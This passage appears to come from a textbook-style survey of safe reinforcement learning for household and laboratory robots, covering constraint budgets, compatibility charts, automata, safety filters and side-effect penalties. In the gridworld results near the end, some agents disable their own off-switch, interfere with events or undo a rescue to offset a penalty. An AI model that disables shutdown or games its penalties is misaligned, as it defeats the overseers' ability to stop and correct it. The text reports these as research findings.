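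The designer may also want to change the budgets after training. A hospital might allow a delivery robot less noise at night and more time for each trip. A policy trained with multipliers fits one set of budgets, so changing them requires retraining. Ni and colleagues study policies that learn from recorded data and receive the remaining budgets as an input at every step. With five levels for each of five budgets, there are $5^5=3{,}125$ combinations, and the recorded data will cover only some of them.

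Earlier methods of this kind use a transformer, a neural network that compares every item in its input with every other. With one constraint, each time step adds four items: the state, the action, the reward still to be earned and the remaining budget. Each further constraint adds its own budget, so with five constraints each step adds eight items. A history of 20 steps then has 160 items instead of 80, and the number of comparisons rises from 6,400 to 25,600. Ni and colleagues replaced the transformer with a network whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the history, and they report 37% less delay when the agent chooses an action.

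The transformer badly violated its constraints when several budgets changed to combinations outside the data. The faster network did better but still did not meet every constraint. Ni and colleagues therefore trained one small network per constraint to predict how much reward the agent can aim for within that budget, and another to set how much each prediction counts. They report that the complete system adapts better to unseen budget combinations than the methods they compared it with.

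When two predictions are equally certain, the system combines them into a weighted average, which can be higher than the tightest constraint allows. Suppose the noise budget allows a return of 8 and the collision budget only 4. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the agent aims for 5, which exceeds the collision budget. The system is safe only if it learns to give nearly all the weight to the tightest constraint.

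Belouadah and colleagues also write their correction for several constraints, each with its own factor $w$, but leave the extension to multiple constraints to future work. We can't yet tell from progress on single constraints, such as theirs, how an algorithm would handle dozens.

Even if an algorithm keeps every hazard within its limit, the permitted risks add up. If each of ten hazards may occur on 1% of runs, up to 10% of runs can include an accident. To keep the total at 1%, the designer has to divide that 1% among the hazards, and with hundreds of hazards each share becomes too small to verify by testing.

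### Do constraints only move the problem?

One objection to constraints is that someone still has to write the cost functions. If nobody thought to prohibit mixing bleach and acid, the robot can mix them without violating any constraint. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that an error in a cost function can make an agent unsafe, just as an error in a reward can, so constraints may simply move the specification problem from rewards to cost functions.

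The objection is correct about omitted hazards. A CMDP needs as many entries as a list of penalties does. But it removes the need to tune the weights against one another, which in the previous section led to 9.8 million possible settings for ten penalties.

Ray and colleagues reply that constraints work alongside methods that infer costs from human data, and that specifying what not to do separately from what to do may make the prohibitions reusable. A reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, but a cost for striking a person is relevant whatever the robot is building. If this is right, the designer writes the cost once, and the effort spent getting it right benefits every later task.

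They present this as a conjecture and did not test it, but they suggested a test in which an agent learns one task under a set of constraints and then moves to another task with the same constraints. The risk is that the agent forgets how to be safe while it learns the new task, even if the cost function carries over perfectly.

The later experiments test related claims. Kim and colleagues transferred constraints from one robot to another and kept them in force when the reward weights changed, but the task was always walking. Ni and colleagues changed the budgets. Neither result shows that a constraint against striking people, developed for a robot that delivers cups, would also work for a robot that folds laundry.

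The case for limits is strongest for hazards whose definition doesn't depend on the task. Hitting someone hard enough to injure them is a hazard in any task, but touching someone isn't, because a robot has to hold a patient to help them out of bed. In the laboratory, a rule against mixing two particular reagents is right for most orders but wrong for an order to make the product of their reaction. A limit on the concentration of toxic gas in the room would work for every order.

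## Covering a class of hazards with one rule

A limit on toxic gas works for every order, but the sensor responds only after the gas has formed. To stop the robot before it pours, the designer needs rules about the reagents themselves, but with 50 reagents there are too many pairs to write a rule for each. One rule can cover many pairs if they are all dangerous for the same reason.

### Reactivity groups

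Chemists sort substances into *reactivity groups*, such as acids, alcohols or peroxides, whose members tend to react in similar ways. A *compatibility chart* has one cell for each pair of groups. If the 50 reagents fall into 12 groups, the chart has

$$\frac{12 \times 13}{2} = 78 \text{ cells}$$

counting each group with itself, instead of one for each of the 1,225 pairs. A new reagent also takes less work. It would add 50 entries to a list of pairs, but the chart needs only one decision, about which group the reagent belongs to. Even triples become manageable, since 12 groups form only 364 of them.

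The chart also covers the case of the robot that skipped the rinsing and switched from hydrochloric to sulphuric to nitric acid as the designer penalised each in turn. A single cell that forbids combining acids with hypochlorites, the family that includes bleach, blocks all three. Many real charts put oxidising acids such as nitric acid in a separate group, so the designer might need two cells. A fourth acid from either group would still need no new rule.

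CAMEO Chemicals, a free database from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency, predicts hazards in this way. It uses nearly 70 reactive groups, so a complete chart has roughly 2,400 cells. The user selects substances, and the program looks up their groups and reports what each pair might do, such as give off heat, catch fire, explode or release a toxic gas.

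The program checks a mixture pair by pair, so its predictions miss any hazard that requires three substances. They also don't account for concentration or temperature, although a drop of dilute acid is a very different hazard from a litre of concentrated acid, and a pair that barely reacts at 20°C may react violently at 80°C. A designer who needs these distinctions has to add separate limits on amounts and temperatures.

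To use a chart in a safety specification, let $G(a)$ be the set of groups that reagent $a$ belongs to, and let $M_{gh}$ be 1 if the cell for groups $g$ and $h$ is dangerous and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{forbid}(a,b)=\max_{g\in G(a),\;h\in G(b)} M_{gh}$$

so a single dangerous cell is enough to forbid the pair. The result can serve as a cost during training or as a check before the robot pours. Either way, the robot has to compare the new reagent with everything already in the flask, so the state must include a record of the contents.

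A chart is also less precise than a list of pairs. Suppose a cell covers five acids and four metals, and only three of the 20 pairs are dangerous. If the designer forbids the cell, the robot loses 17 harmless combinations, some of which the laboratory may need. The designer can write exceptions or split a group in two, but either change adds entries to check.

Misclassifying a chemical also does more damage than making a mistake about one pair. If someone files a peroxide under alcohols, the robot judges all 49 of its pairings by the wrong row. But a second chemist can check all 50 classifications in about a day. Even a correct chart can't protect against a mislabeled bottle. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a safety framework for *self-driving laboratories*, where software plans the experiments and robots carry them out. It lists incidents reported from these laboratories, including misidentified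 materials that led to incompatible combinations.

### Rules about order and time

Some procedures are safe only in the right order. If a reagent gives off heat, the robot should start cooling before adding it. A compatibility chart can't express this, because the substances are the same in either order. A rule based only on the current action can't either, since pouring is safe or dangerous depending on what the robot did earlier.

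A *finite automaton* can keep track of this. It has a fixed number of states and moves between them as events occur. For the cooling rule, three states are enough:

| Current state | Cooling starts | Cooling stops | Robot adds reagent | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling off (initial state) | Cooling on | Cooling off | Violation | Cooling off |
| Cooling on | Cooling on | Cooling off | Cooling on | Cooling on |
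| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

If the robot starts the cooling, stops it and then adds the reagent, the automaton ends in the violation state. If it instead adds the reagent before stopping the cooling, there is no violation. This may be a mistake in the rule, because the robot could switch off the cooling one second after pouring, while the reaction is still giving off heat. Forbidding that would take a fourth state, for a reaction in progress. Such a gap is easier to notice in a table of transitions than in the sentence "start the cooling before adding the reagent".

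Designers can also write such rules in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for runs that end. The formula $G\varphi$ means $\varphi$ is true at every step, and $F\varphi$ means it is true at some step. The formula $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ means $\psi$ is true at some step and $\varphi$ is true at every step before then. A program can translate any formula in this logic into an automaton.

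The formula $\neg\text{add}\;U\;\text{cool}$ misstates the cooling rule in two ways. It requires the cooling to start at some point, so an order that needs neither the reagent nor the cooling would violate it, and it lets the robot add the reagent in the same step as it starts the cooling. The *release* operator avoids both problems. The formula $\text{cool}\;R\;\neg\text{add}$ forbids adding the reagent up to and including the step when the cooling starts, and forever if the cooling never starts. Unlike the table, neither formula covers cooling that stops again.

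Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, used automata to assign costs in reinforcement learning. One function translates each step of the agent's experience into an event, such as "cooling starts". The automaton changes state in response, and another function assigns a cost to the new state. The agent also receives the automaton's state as part of its input, because otherwise an agent standing in front of an open flask couldn't tell whether pouring would incur a cost.

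They tested the idea in 12 Safety Gym environments with an algorithm that used a Lagrange multiplier. The automaton tracked how close the robot was to a hazard, using ten levels. In 11 of the 12 environments, agents that received the automaton's state had a lower cost rate over all of training than agents that did not. The final policies of the agents with the state violated the limit by less in nine environments and by more in three, and earned a higher return in seven. These results moderately support adding the automaton's state, but the rule was about distance from an obstacle, which a robot can usually judge without remembering the past.

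The automaton can also help with late penalties. Quint and colleagues estimate how many steps usually pass between each automaton state and the next violation, and assign the state a danger level of

$$\Phi=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/t_0}$$

where $t$ is that estimate and $t_0$ is a reference time. If $t_0$ is 40 steps, the level is 0.84 for a state 10 steps from a violation and 0.03 for one 200 steps away. The agent incurs a small cost when it moves to a more dangerous state and gets it back when it retreats, so it receives a warning before anything goes wrong.

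### When the rules multiply

A single automaton is small, but several rules apply at once. Ten rules with three states each have

$$3^{10}=59{,}049$$

joint states. Grouping the reagents made the list of pairs much shorter, but rules about order bring back exponential growth, this time in the number of rules.

Designers rarely have to build the joint automaton. Quint and colleagues define a separate automaton for each constraint, so ten rules with three states each require 30 states in total. Each automaton adds three numbers to the agent's input, which their method compresses to one. A filter that blocks violations removes the violation state from each rule, leaving $2^{10}=1{,}024$ joint states. If four of the ten rules depend on whether the cooling is on, they can share the part that tracks it, reducing the joint states to $2^7=128$.

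The joint states still matter for finding conflicts between rules that are each easy to obey. Suppose one rule forbids adding the reagent unless the cooling is on, and another forbids cooling while the lid is open, because moisture would condense in the flask. The robot can only add the reagent through the open lid, so it can't complete the order without breaking a rule. A computer can search the 59,049 joint states of 10 rules for such conflicts almost instantly, but 20 rules have about 3.5 billion. *Safe-SDL* identifies this growth as a limit on *model checking*, the automated search of every state a system could reach. It recommends keeping the safety-critical logic in a small component that engineers can verify separately.

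### Checking an action before the robot carries it out

An automaton can also filter actions. Quint and colleagues let the agent choose an action, then look up the state the automaton would enter next. If that state is a violation, they try the agent's next-best action, and so on until one is acceptable. For the cooling rule, the filter would block the robot from adding the reagent while the cooling is off. This takes no knowledge of physics, because the robot's own actions trigger every event in the rule.

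Avoiding most physical hazards requires predicting how the robot or its surroundings will move. Suppose the household robot is heading for a glass door 0.4 metres away. The robot chooses a new speed ten times a second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The agent proposes a speed of 1.2 metres per second. We ignore the short time the robot needs to change speed.

1. **Predict.** At speed $v$, the robot covers $0.1v$ metres before its next decision and another $v^2/4$ metres while braking. At 1.2 metres per second, this adds up to 0.48 metres.
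2. **Check.** The door is only 0.4 metres away, so the proposed speed is unsafe.
3. **Replace.** The highest speed at which the robot can still stop in time is 1.08 metres per second, so the filter substitutes it.
4. **Fall back.** If the filter finds no safe speed or runs out of time, the robot brakes. This works because the filter confirmed at the previous step that braking from here would be enough.

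The guarantee carries over from each step to the next because the filter accepts an action only if a safe stop is still possible afterwards. The robot must therefore start somewhere it can stop safely, and the filter needs accurate figures for distance and braking. If the sensor reads 0.4 metres when the door is 0.35 metres away, the robot brakes too late and hits the glass at about 0.45 metres per second. If the sensor is right but the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared, it hits the door at 0.54 metres per second. The designer can guard against the sensor error by subtracting 5 centimetres from every measurement, which lowers the permitted speed at a reading of 0.4 metres only from 1.08 to 1.0 metres per second.

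Stopping isn't always safe. A robot carrying a pan of soup may spill it on the person it is trying to avoid if it brakes hard. In a laboratory, an emergency stop that cuts all power also turns off the cooling. The designer has to choose a fallback for each situation, and some situations require a sequence of actions.

### Learning the fallback for a quadrotor

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses reinforcement learning to train such a manoeuvre. In its most demanding test, a simulated quadrotor must follow a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 metres, centred 2 metres above the ground. The top of the loop is at 3.5 metres, but the drone must stay below a ceiling of 3 metres, so the task reward encourages it to break the safety rule.

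The designer first chooses a *base set*, a small set of states in which a simple controller can provably keep the drone safe indefinitely. A *backup policy* then learns to reach the base set from elsewhere without crossing the ceiling. Its training reward is $\beta^N$ if it arrives safely after $N$ steps and 0 if it fails, where $\beta$ is below 1, so it learns to recover as quickly as possible.

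At each decision, the filter simulates the recovery from the drone's current state and calculates how each possible command would change it. It then solves

$$u^*=\arg\min_u \|u-u_{\text{agent}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to a safe recovery remaining possible}$$

to find the acceptable command closest to the one the agent proposed. Nobody has to prove that the learned backup policy works everywhere. If it can't recover from some state, the simulated recovery fails and the filter keeps the drone away from that state. A poor backup policy makes the drone more cautious, but not less safe.

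The learned policy could recover from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one. In states close to the ceiling, the figures were 69.3% and 35.5%. The researchers trained each method ten times and tested each result in 1,000 episodes:

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
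| Lagrange multiplier | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Filter with hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Filter with learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m |

The high penalty did almost as well on safety, failing in about ten of 10,000 episodes, with a worst violation of only 4 millimetres. But its position error was nearly twice as large, and nobody could have known before testing that the violations would be so small. With the filter, the designer doesn't have to rely on training having gone well.

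When the researchers added the filter only after training, every episode was still safe, but the tracking errors were 41% to 45% larger than when the agent trained with it. When they removed the filter from an agent that had trained with it, no episode was safe. Such an agent can propose commands that would take it through the ceiling, because the filter always corrects them. If an engineer later disabled the filter to save computing time, the drone would be much more dangerous than one trained with a penalty.

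Adding hazards took fairly little extra computation. The filter checks each limit at 101 points along the simulated recovery, so the number of inequalities grows linearly with the number of limits. Adding two walls to the existing ceiling limit raised the number from 110 to 312, but the time per decision rose only from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds, and the drone still never broke a limit. A hundred limits would need about 10,100 inequalities. However, the researchers had to redesign the base set and retrain both policies to add the two walls.

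The proof requires a known, deterministic model of the drone's motion, so it doesn't cover gusts of wind. The drone must start in a state from which the backup policy can recover, and the controller must act often enough that nothing dangerous happens between checks. The researchers leave tests on real hardware, uncertain motion, and safety limits that depend on perception for future work. A perfect safety record in simulation therefore shows that the method works as proved when the model is exact, but not how often a real drone would hit the ceiling.

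### Operating limits in self-driving laboratories

*Safe-SDL* proposes writing all of a laboratory's operating limits in the same form. Each limit is a function $c_i(x)$ of the laboratory's state, and operation is permitted only while $c_i(x)\le 0$ for every $i$. For a tank that must not exceed 90°C, the function is the temperature minus 90. Other functions cover pressure, areas a robot arm must not enter, chemical compatibility and the order of steps.

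For quantities that change gradually, the framework uses a *control barrier function*, which slows a process down as it approaches its limit. For the tank, the condition could be

$$\frac{dT}{dt}\le \gamma\,(90-T)$$

With $\gamma=0.1$ per minute, the temperature may rise by 1 degree per minute at 80°C, by 0.1 degrees per minute at 89°C and not at all at 90°C. A filter changes the agent's command only as much as this condition requires. The guarantee holds only if the cooling is strong enough to satisfy the condition, so it does not apply in a thermal runaway.

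Chemical compatibility doesn't suit this method, because two reagents don't become gradually more mixed as the robot approaches the flask. A yes-or-no rule has to be enforced before the robot acts. *Safe-SDL* therefore also proposes treating each operation like a transaction in a bank's database. The software records the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the whole operation and tests the result against every limit. The robot acts only after these steps, and sensors then confirm the outcome.

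In one of its examples, an AI planner plans to inject a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a temperature of 300°C, so the software rejects the command, and the planner switches to adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The framework is a proposal that draws on existing laboratory systems. Its examples show how the checks could fit together, but they don't measure how many dangerous commands the combined checks would catch.

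In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built that simulates each block of commands before sending it to real liquid-handling equipment. The software tracks the contents and volume of every container, which is the information needed to apply a compatibility chart. In one case, an AI agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough. The simulator rejected the command because the tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was only 71.2 millimetres long, so the agent used seven tips instead. The system also has chemical compatibility rules, but the case studies used only dye and water, so they don't show whether those rules work.

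The same study includes an example of an inaccurate model. The agent was supposed to halve the concentration of several dyes repeatedly. The simulator's volumes were right, but on the real plate dense dye settled at the bottom of each well, where the pipette tips picked it up again. Each step diluted most of the dyes by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 instead of 2. At 1.45, a sample would be about five times as concentrated as planned after five steps. With dye, this error only spoils the measurement, but a filter that relied on the planned concentration of a toxic reagent could let through a dangerous mixture. Video and measurements from the real plate helped the operator find the cause.

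Veeramani and colleagues tested their safety checks on a real mobile robot in a chemistry laboratory. They ran it 30 times with staged hazards, such as spilled liquid and broken glass, and 30 times without. The robot detected every hazard and raised no false alarms. Without the checks, all the runs with hazards failed. The checks made hazard-free runs between 8% and 57% longer, depending on the task. Thirty runs without a miss are encouraging, but a system that missed almost one hazard in ten would still have about a 5% chance of achieving that.

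Combining the gas sensor with cameras was important because each missed some hazards. Veeramani and colleagues set the threshold for organic vapour at 2.5 parts per million, the average reading near sealed vials of three solvents. Vapour from exposed isopropanol often stayed below this threshold, but the isopropanol could still be visible to a camera. The cameras sometimes missed small transparent objects. A design that stops when any sensor detects a hazard misses fewer hazards but causes more unnecessary stops, so the robot used a second check to decide whether to continue or wait for a chemist.

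A filter can also work without a list of hazards, by responding to signs that the agent is outside its experience. In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15 neural networks to imitate demonstrations of handling glassware. When the networks output conflicting movement commands for long enough, a simple rule-based controller takes over. In simulation, this raised the success rate of five networks on a pick-and-place task from 63.7% to as much as 98.3%.

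Results were worse for inserting a vial into a rack. Even with the most cautious threshold, 23% to 33% of attempts ended with a dropped or badly tilted vial, and switching controllers didn't lower that rate compared with using the networks alone. The networks could agree on a slightly wrong position, which didn't trigger the switch, and the backup controller couldn't recover a vial once it had fallen. In the lifting task, the backup controller itself sometimes tipped the object over. Jones and colleagues also demonstrated the pick-and-place task on a real robot arm, but all their success and failure rates come from simulation. Disagreement between networks is a useful extra check, but it can't replace explicit limits on known hazards.

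### Permitting instead of forbidding

A designer can instead block every action except those on an approved list. The list may be much shorter. If the laboratory's orders use only 150 of the 1,225 reagent pairs, a chemist can judge those in 25 hours at ten minutes each, and the rule blocks the rest.

If a harmless pair is missing from a list of permitted pairs, the robot refuses the order and someone has to review it, whereas the robot can mix a dangerous pair that is missing from a list of forbidden pairs. The chemist's mistakes also let fewer dangerous pairs through when she lists permitted ones. When she found only 58 of the 61 dangerous pairs, the robot could still mix the other three. With the same error rate, a list of 150 permitted pairs would contain about 0.4 dangerous ones on average, assuming that the pairs the laboratory orders are no more likely to be dangerous than others.

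In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) restricted an agent to permitted actions on a real instrument that separates and identifies chemicals. The agent was a language model, not a reinforcement learning system, but the same checks could be placed between any agent and the instrument. Once a researcher had approved the measurement method, the injection volume, the samples and a budget of 20 injections, the agent could work within these limits without asking for approval each time. It submitted 13 samples during one period of almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher. The software refused 12 requests during the first 52 minutes, including one to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled the agent to act.

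The weak point was the process for changing the limits. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the budget to 30 injections to measure every sample. The interface could not amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the database, bypassing the approval process. The change did no harm, and the campaign used only 20 injections. But people will often want to extend a restrictive list, and if the official process is slow or missing, they will find another way. A laboratory that relies on a list of permitted actions therefore needs a quick way to review additions.

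An approved action can also be dangerous in circumstances that the list doesn't mention. "Add acid to flask B" may be on the list because flask B is normally clean. The entry has to include the condition that the flask is empty or holds only compatible substances, and checking that condition requires the compatibility chart and the record of contents. The list and the chart work well together if the chart treats any unclassified reagent as incompatible with everything. A new reagent then stays on the shelf until someone assigns it to a group.

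A complete list of permitted actions is much harder to write for the household robot. A home contains too many objects, and their positions change every day, so a robot that may touch only approved objects would keep stopping to ask for help. The designer could instead permit a few kinds of movement, such as travelling slowly along clear floor, and require approval for anything involving heat, blades or glass. This rule would still depend on the robot recognising, for example, that a vase is made of glass.

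## Penalising side effects in general

A designer could set a single penalty on any change a household robot makes that its task doesn't need, instead of writing separate rules about vases, scratched tables and shorted sockets. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) argue for a general heuristic of this kind because writing down every safety constraint is laborious, brittle and unlikely to scale.

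Such a penalty needs an *impact measure*, a number for how much the agent has changed its environment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the measure into two choices. The agent receives

$$r - w \cdot d(s;\,s')$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $w$ is the penalty weight and $s$ is the state the agent has brought about. The state $s'$ is the *baseline*, which the designer compares it with, and $d$ is the *deviation measure*, which sets how far apart the two states are. A poor choice of either can give the agent a reason to do something harmful.

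### What to compare with

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the home as the robot found it. This works if nobody else changes anything. But if someone eats the soup, the home can never return to a state with a full bowl, and the robot incurs a penalty. It can avoid the penalty by taking the bowl away before anyone eats, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*.

The *inaction* baseline is the state the home would be in if the robot had done nothing since the start. The soup disappears in that case too, so the robot has no reason to interfere. This baseline causes problems when the task is to prevent something. Suppose a robot earns 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. If the penalty is 1 point at each of the remaining 18 steps, the robot finishes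 with 32. It can keep most of the 50 by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state that would have resulted if the robot had skipped only its latest action. The penalty applies to each change once, when the robot makes it, and the robot gains nothing by undoing a rescue. However, comparing the actual state with the baseline immediately after the action misses delayed harm. When the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is not yet broken, and by the time it falls, it would fall whether or not the robot skipped its latest action. The designer therefore has to simulate what follows from both states if the robot does nothing more, and compare the results, which requires a model of the environment.

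"Doing nothing" also needs a sensible definition. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent measured against that outcome would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) add in *SafeLife 1.0* that such an agent may find letting go of the wheel the least disruptive option. For a robot carrying a pan of soup, inaction should mean holding the pan still rather than relaxing its grip.

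### How to measure the change

One obvious deviation measure is whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. It is 0 if the agent can return and 1 if it can't, so breaking a hundred vases counts the same as breaking one. Once the task has required one irreversible action, this measure gives the agent no reason to avoid others, which Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, describes as a "what the hell effect". For example, after a laboratory robot runs its first irreversible reaction, any further irreversible damage would add nothing to its penalty.

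*Relative reachability* counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of all states. In the simplest version, $R(s;x)$ is 1 if the agent can get from $s$ to $x$ and 0 if it can't. A discounted version assigns lower values to states that take longer to reach, so it also penalises changes that the agent could reverse with some effort.

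Suppose a home has ten vases, each intact or broken, giving $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible arrangements. The robot can break vases but can't mend them. While all ten are intact, it can reach every arrangement. Breaking one leaves 512 within reach, for a deviation of 0.5. Breaking a second adds 0.25, and each later break adds half as much as the one before, so the tenth adds only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state separately, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, because people care about some states much more than others.

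The number of states is also a computational problem, because the computer must now list the combinations for the designer. With 100 possible positions for the robot, the ten vases give 102,400 states and more than 10 billion pairs to check. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure is impractical beyond very small environments and propose using a set of representative states. An agent can also estimate reversibility from the order of events in its observations, a method that *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces to work from 2021. If the agent sees intact vases break but never sees broken ones become intact, breaking a vase is probably irreversible.

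*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) measures changes in what the agent could achieve instead of where it could go. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't have to pursue. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could still earn for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. With $N$ goals, the penalty before weighting is

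$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Suppose the household robot's auxiliary goals are folding laundry, arranging flowers in the vase and keeping the hallway clear. If it does nothing, it could earn 5 for each. If it breaks the vase, the values are 5, 1 and 3, because there is no vase for the flowers and there are shards in the hallway. The penalty is

$$\frac{|5-5|+|1-5|+|3-5|}{3}=2$$

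Driving through the vase gains the robot 0.32 in reward but breaks the vase at step 10, so any penalty weight above about 0.18 makes the detour worthwhile.

The original version, in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), divides the sum of the changes by the total value after doing nothing. This gives $6/15=0.4$, and the weight has to exceed 0.89. The division keeps the penalty the same if someone doubles all the auxiliary rewards, but it also means a designer can't copy a weight from one version of the formula to the other.

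Turner and colleagues argue that spilled paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, and broken equipment with every product it could have made. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if the designer forgot to include it among them.

### Permitted changes and future tasks

In *whitelisting*, the designer lists acceptable changes and the agent is penalised for any others. TurnTrout's 2018 post *Worrying about the Vase* describes an agent that assigns probabilities to what each object is. If its actions turn what was probably a vase into what is probably a heap of shards, it incurs a penalty proportional to the shift in probabilities, unless "vase to shards" is on the list. Each entry permits a change in only one direction, so allowing the agent to mend a vase doesn't allow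 it to break one.

In 100 random grids of up to five squares by five, an ordinary agent broke more than 80 objects. The whitelisting agent finished every level without breaking any, as long as its object recognition was not too noisy. As with the laboratory's list of permitted actions, a missing entry makes the robot lose an opportunity instead of causing an accident. But the method detects only changes in what objects appear to be. TurnTrout points out that it would not penalise passing a strong magnet over a hard drive. It would also miss one clear liquid turning into another, which is common in a chemistry laboratory.

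The future-tasks method, from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), rewards the agent for keeping later tasks possible. Suppose one in ten of the household robot's future jobs involves the vase and such a job earns 10 points. If we count only the next job and ignore discounting, breaking the vase loses an average of 1 point, which is more than the 0.32 it gains. The penalty's size now comes from a forecast that a designer could check against past jobs. The paper reports that the method gives the agent no incentive to interfere and works even if the current task requires irreversible actions. The designer still has to choose the distribution of future tasks, and the guarantee against interference does not yet extend to environments with chance events.

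*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a similar idea to a planner for a block-moving robot. The robot must clear block F out of the way before putting block A in a red region. A planner that considers only this task puts F in the blue region, where the next task needs space for block B, so the robot has to move F again. The anticipatory planner puts F in an unused white region, which takes slightly more effort at first but leaves the blue region free for B. Both methods protect only what matters for the robot's own later work, so they give a robot no signal to avoid frightening the neighbour's cat if it never has to deal with the cat.

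### What the gridworlds tested

A *gridworld* is a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time. Turner and colleagues used five, each with one possible side effect. The agent could see a reward of 1 for completing its task, but not the 2 points that the experimenters deducted for the side effect. The 30 auxiliary goals assigned random rewards to states. "Yes" in the table means that the agent achieved the best outcome.

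| Agent | Doesn't wedge a crate in a corner | Doesn't bump into a person | Doesn't disable its off-switch | Doesn't put a rescued vase back | Doesn't stop a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
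| AUP, penalising decreases only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The penalty caused the interference and offsetting failures in the last two columns. The agent without a penalty had no reason to do either, so it did better there than some of the others. The other agents in the table could plan with a perfect model of their environment. A version of AUP that learned without a model disabled the off-switch, because it compared only one step ahead and so gave the delayed shutdown too little weight.

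As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough for the agent to avoid the side effect with the crate. The penalty weight $w$ mattered more than the number of goals. The main experiments used $w = 0.67$, and at smaller values the side effect began to occur. When $w$ was above 1, the agent never finished the task in any environment. This is because reaching the goal ends the episode, so every auxiliary value falls to zero and the scaled penalty is 1. The agent then receives $1-w$ for success, which is negative.

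Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines and deviation measures in three other gridworlds. In the one with a box, the short route pushes the box into a corner, and the longer route pushes it to the right, where it can still be recovered. Measuring only whether the agent could return to the baseline failed here with all three baselines, because moving the box at all was irreversible. Relative reachability and AUP chose the longer route. For each combination of baseline and deviation measure, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure hidden from the agent, which in the box environment deducts 10 for a box in the corner. Their results therefore show what each method can do with a well-chosen weight, but a designer can't choose the weight this way in a new building, where nobody has scored the side effects.

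### SafeLife and the sweep over weights

Gridworlds with only one possible side effect are a weak test of a method meant to avoid side effects in general. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife, whose levels each contain many opportunities for damage. It uses the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked squares or removing red ones, then leaves through an exit. Green patterns earn it nothing, but they are fragile and often in the way. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with how they would have developed without the agent. A score of 0 means the agent did not disturb them.

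The first experiments penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives the fraction of the task completed, followed by the side-effect score, averaged over 100 test levels that each agent played ten times.

| Penalty weight | Creating patterns | Removing patterns | Removing patterns, with random growth nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.76 / 0.28 |
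| 0.5 | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.70 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.19 | 0.29 / 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.10 | not reported |

In the first two tasks, a penalty weight of 1.0 was a reasonable compromise, although the agent still did considerable damage. The same weight ruined performance in the task where new cells appear at random. A weight of 0.5 also raised the disturbance of the randomly growing yellow cells in that task from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new growth to restore the starting state. In a fourth task, where the agent only had to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 reduced its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the side effects.

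In the removal task, a finer sweep in Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* found an abrupt change at a penalty weight of about 0.35. Below that, the weight made little difference. As it rose further, performance collapsed before side effects fell, so the agents in between were neither useful nor safe. For creating patterns, the score was 75 times the fraction of the task completed, plus up to 25 for speed, minus 200 times the side effects. An agent that finishes half the task in 500 steps falls below zero once its side-effect score exceeds 0.25. Every agent in the sweep scored worse than an agent that does nothing, which scores zero.

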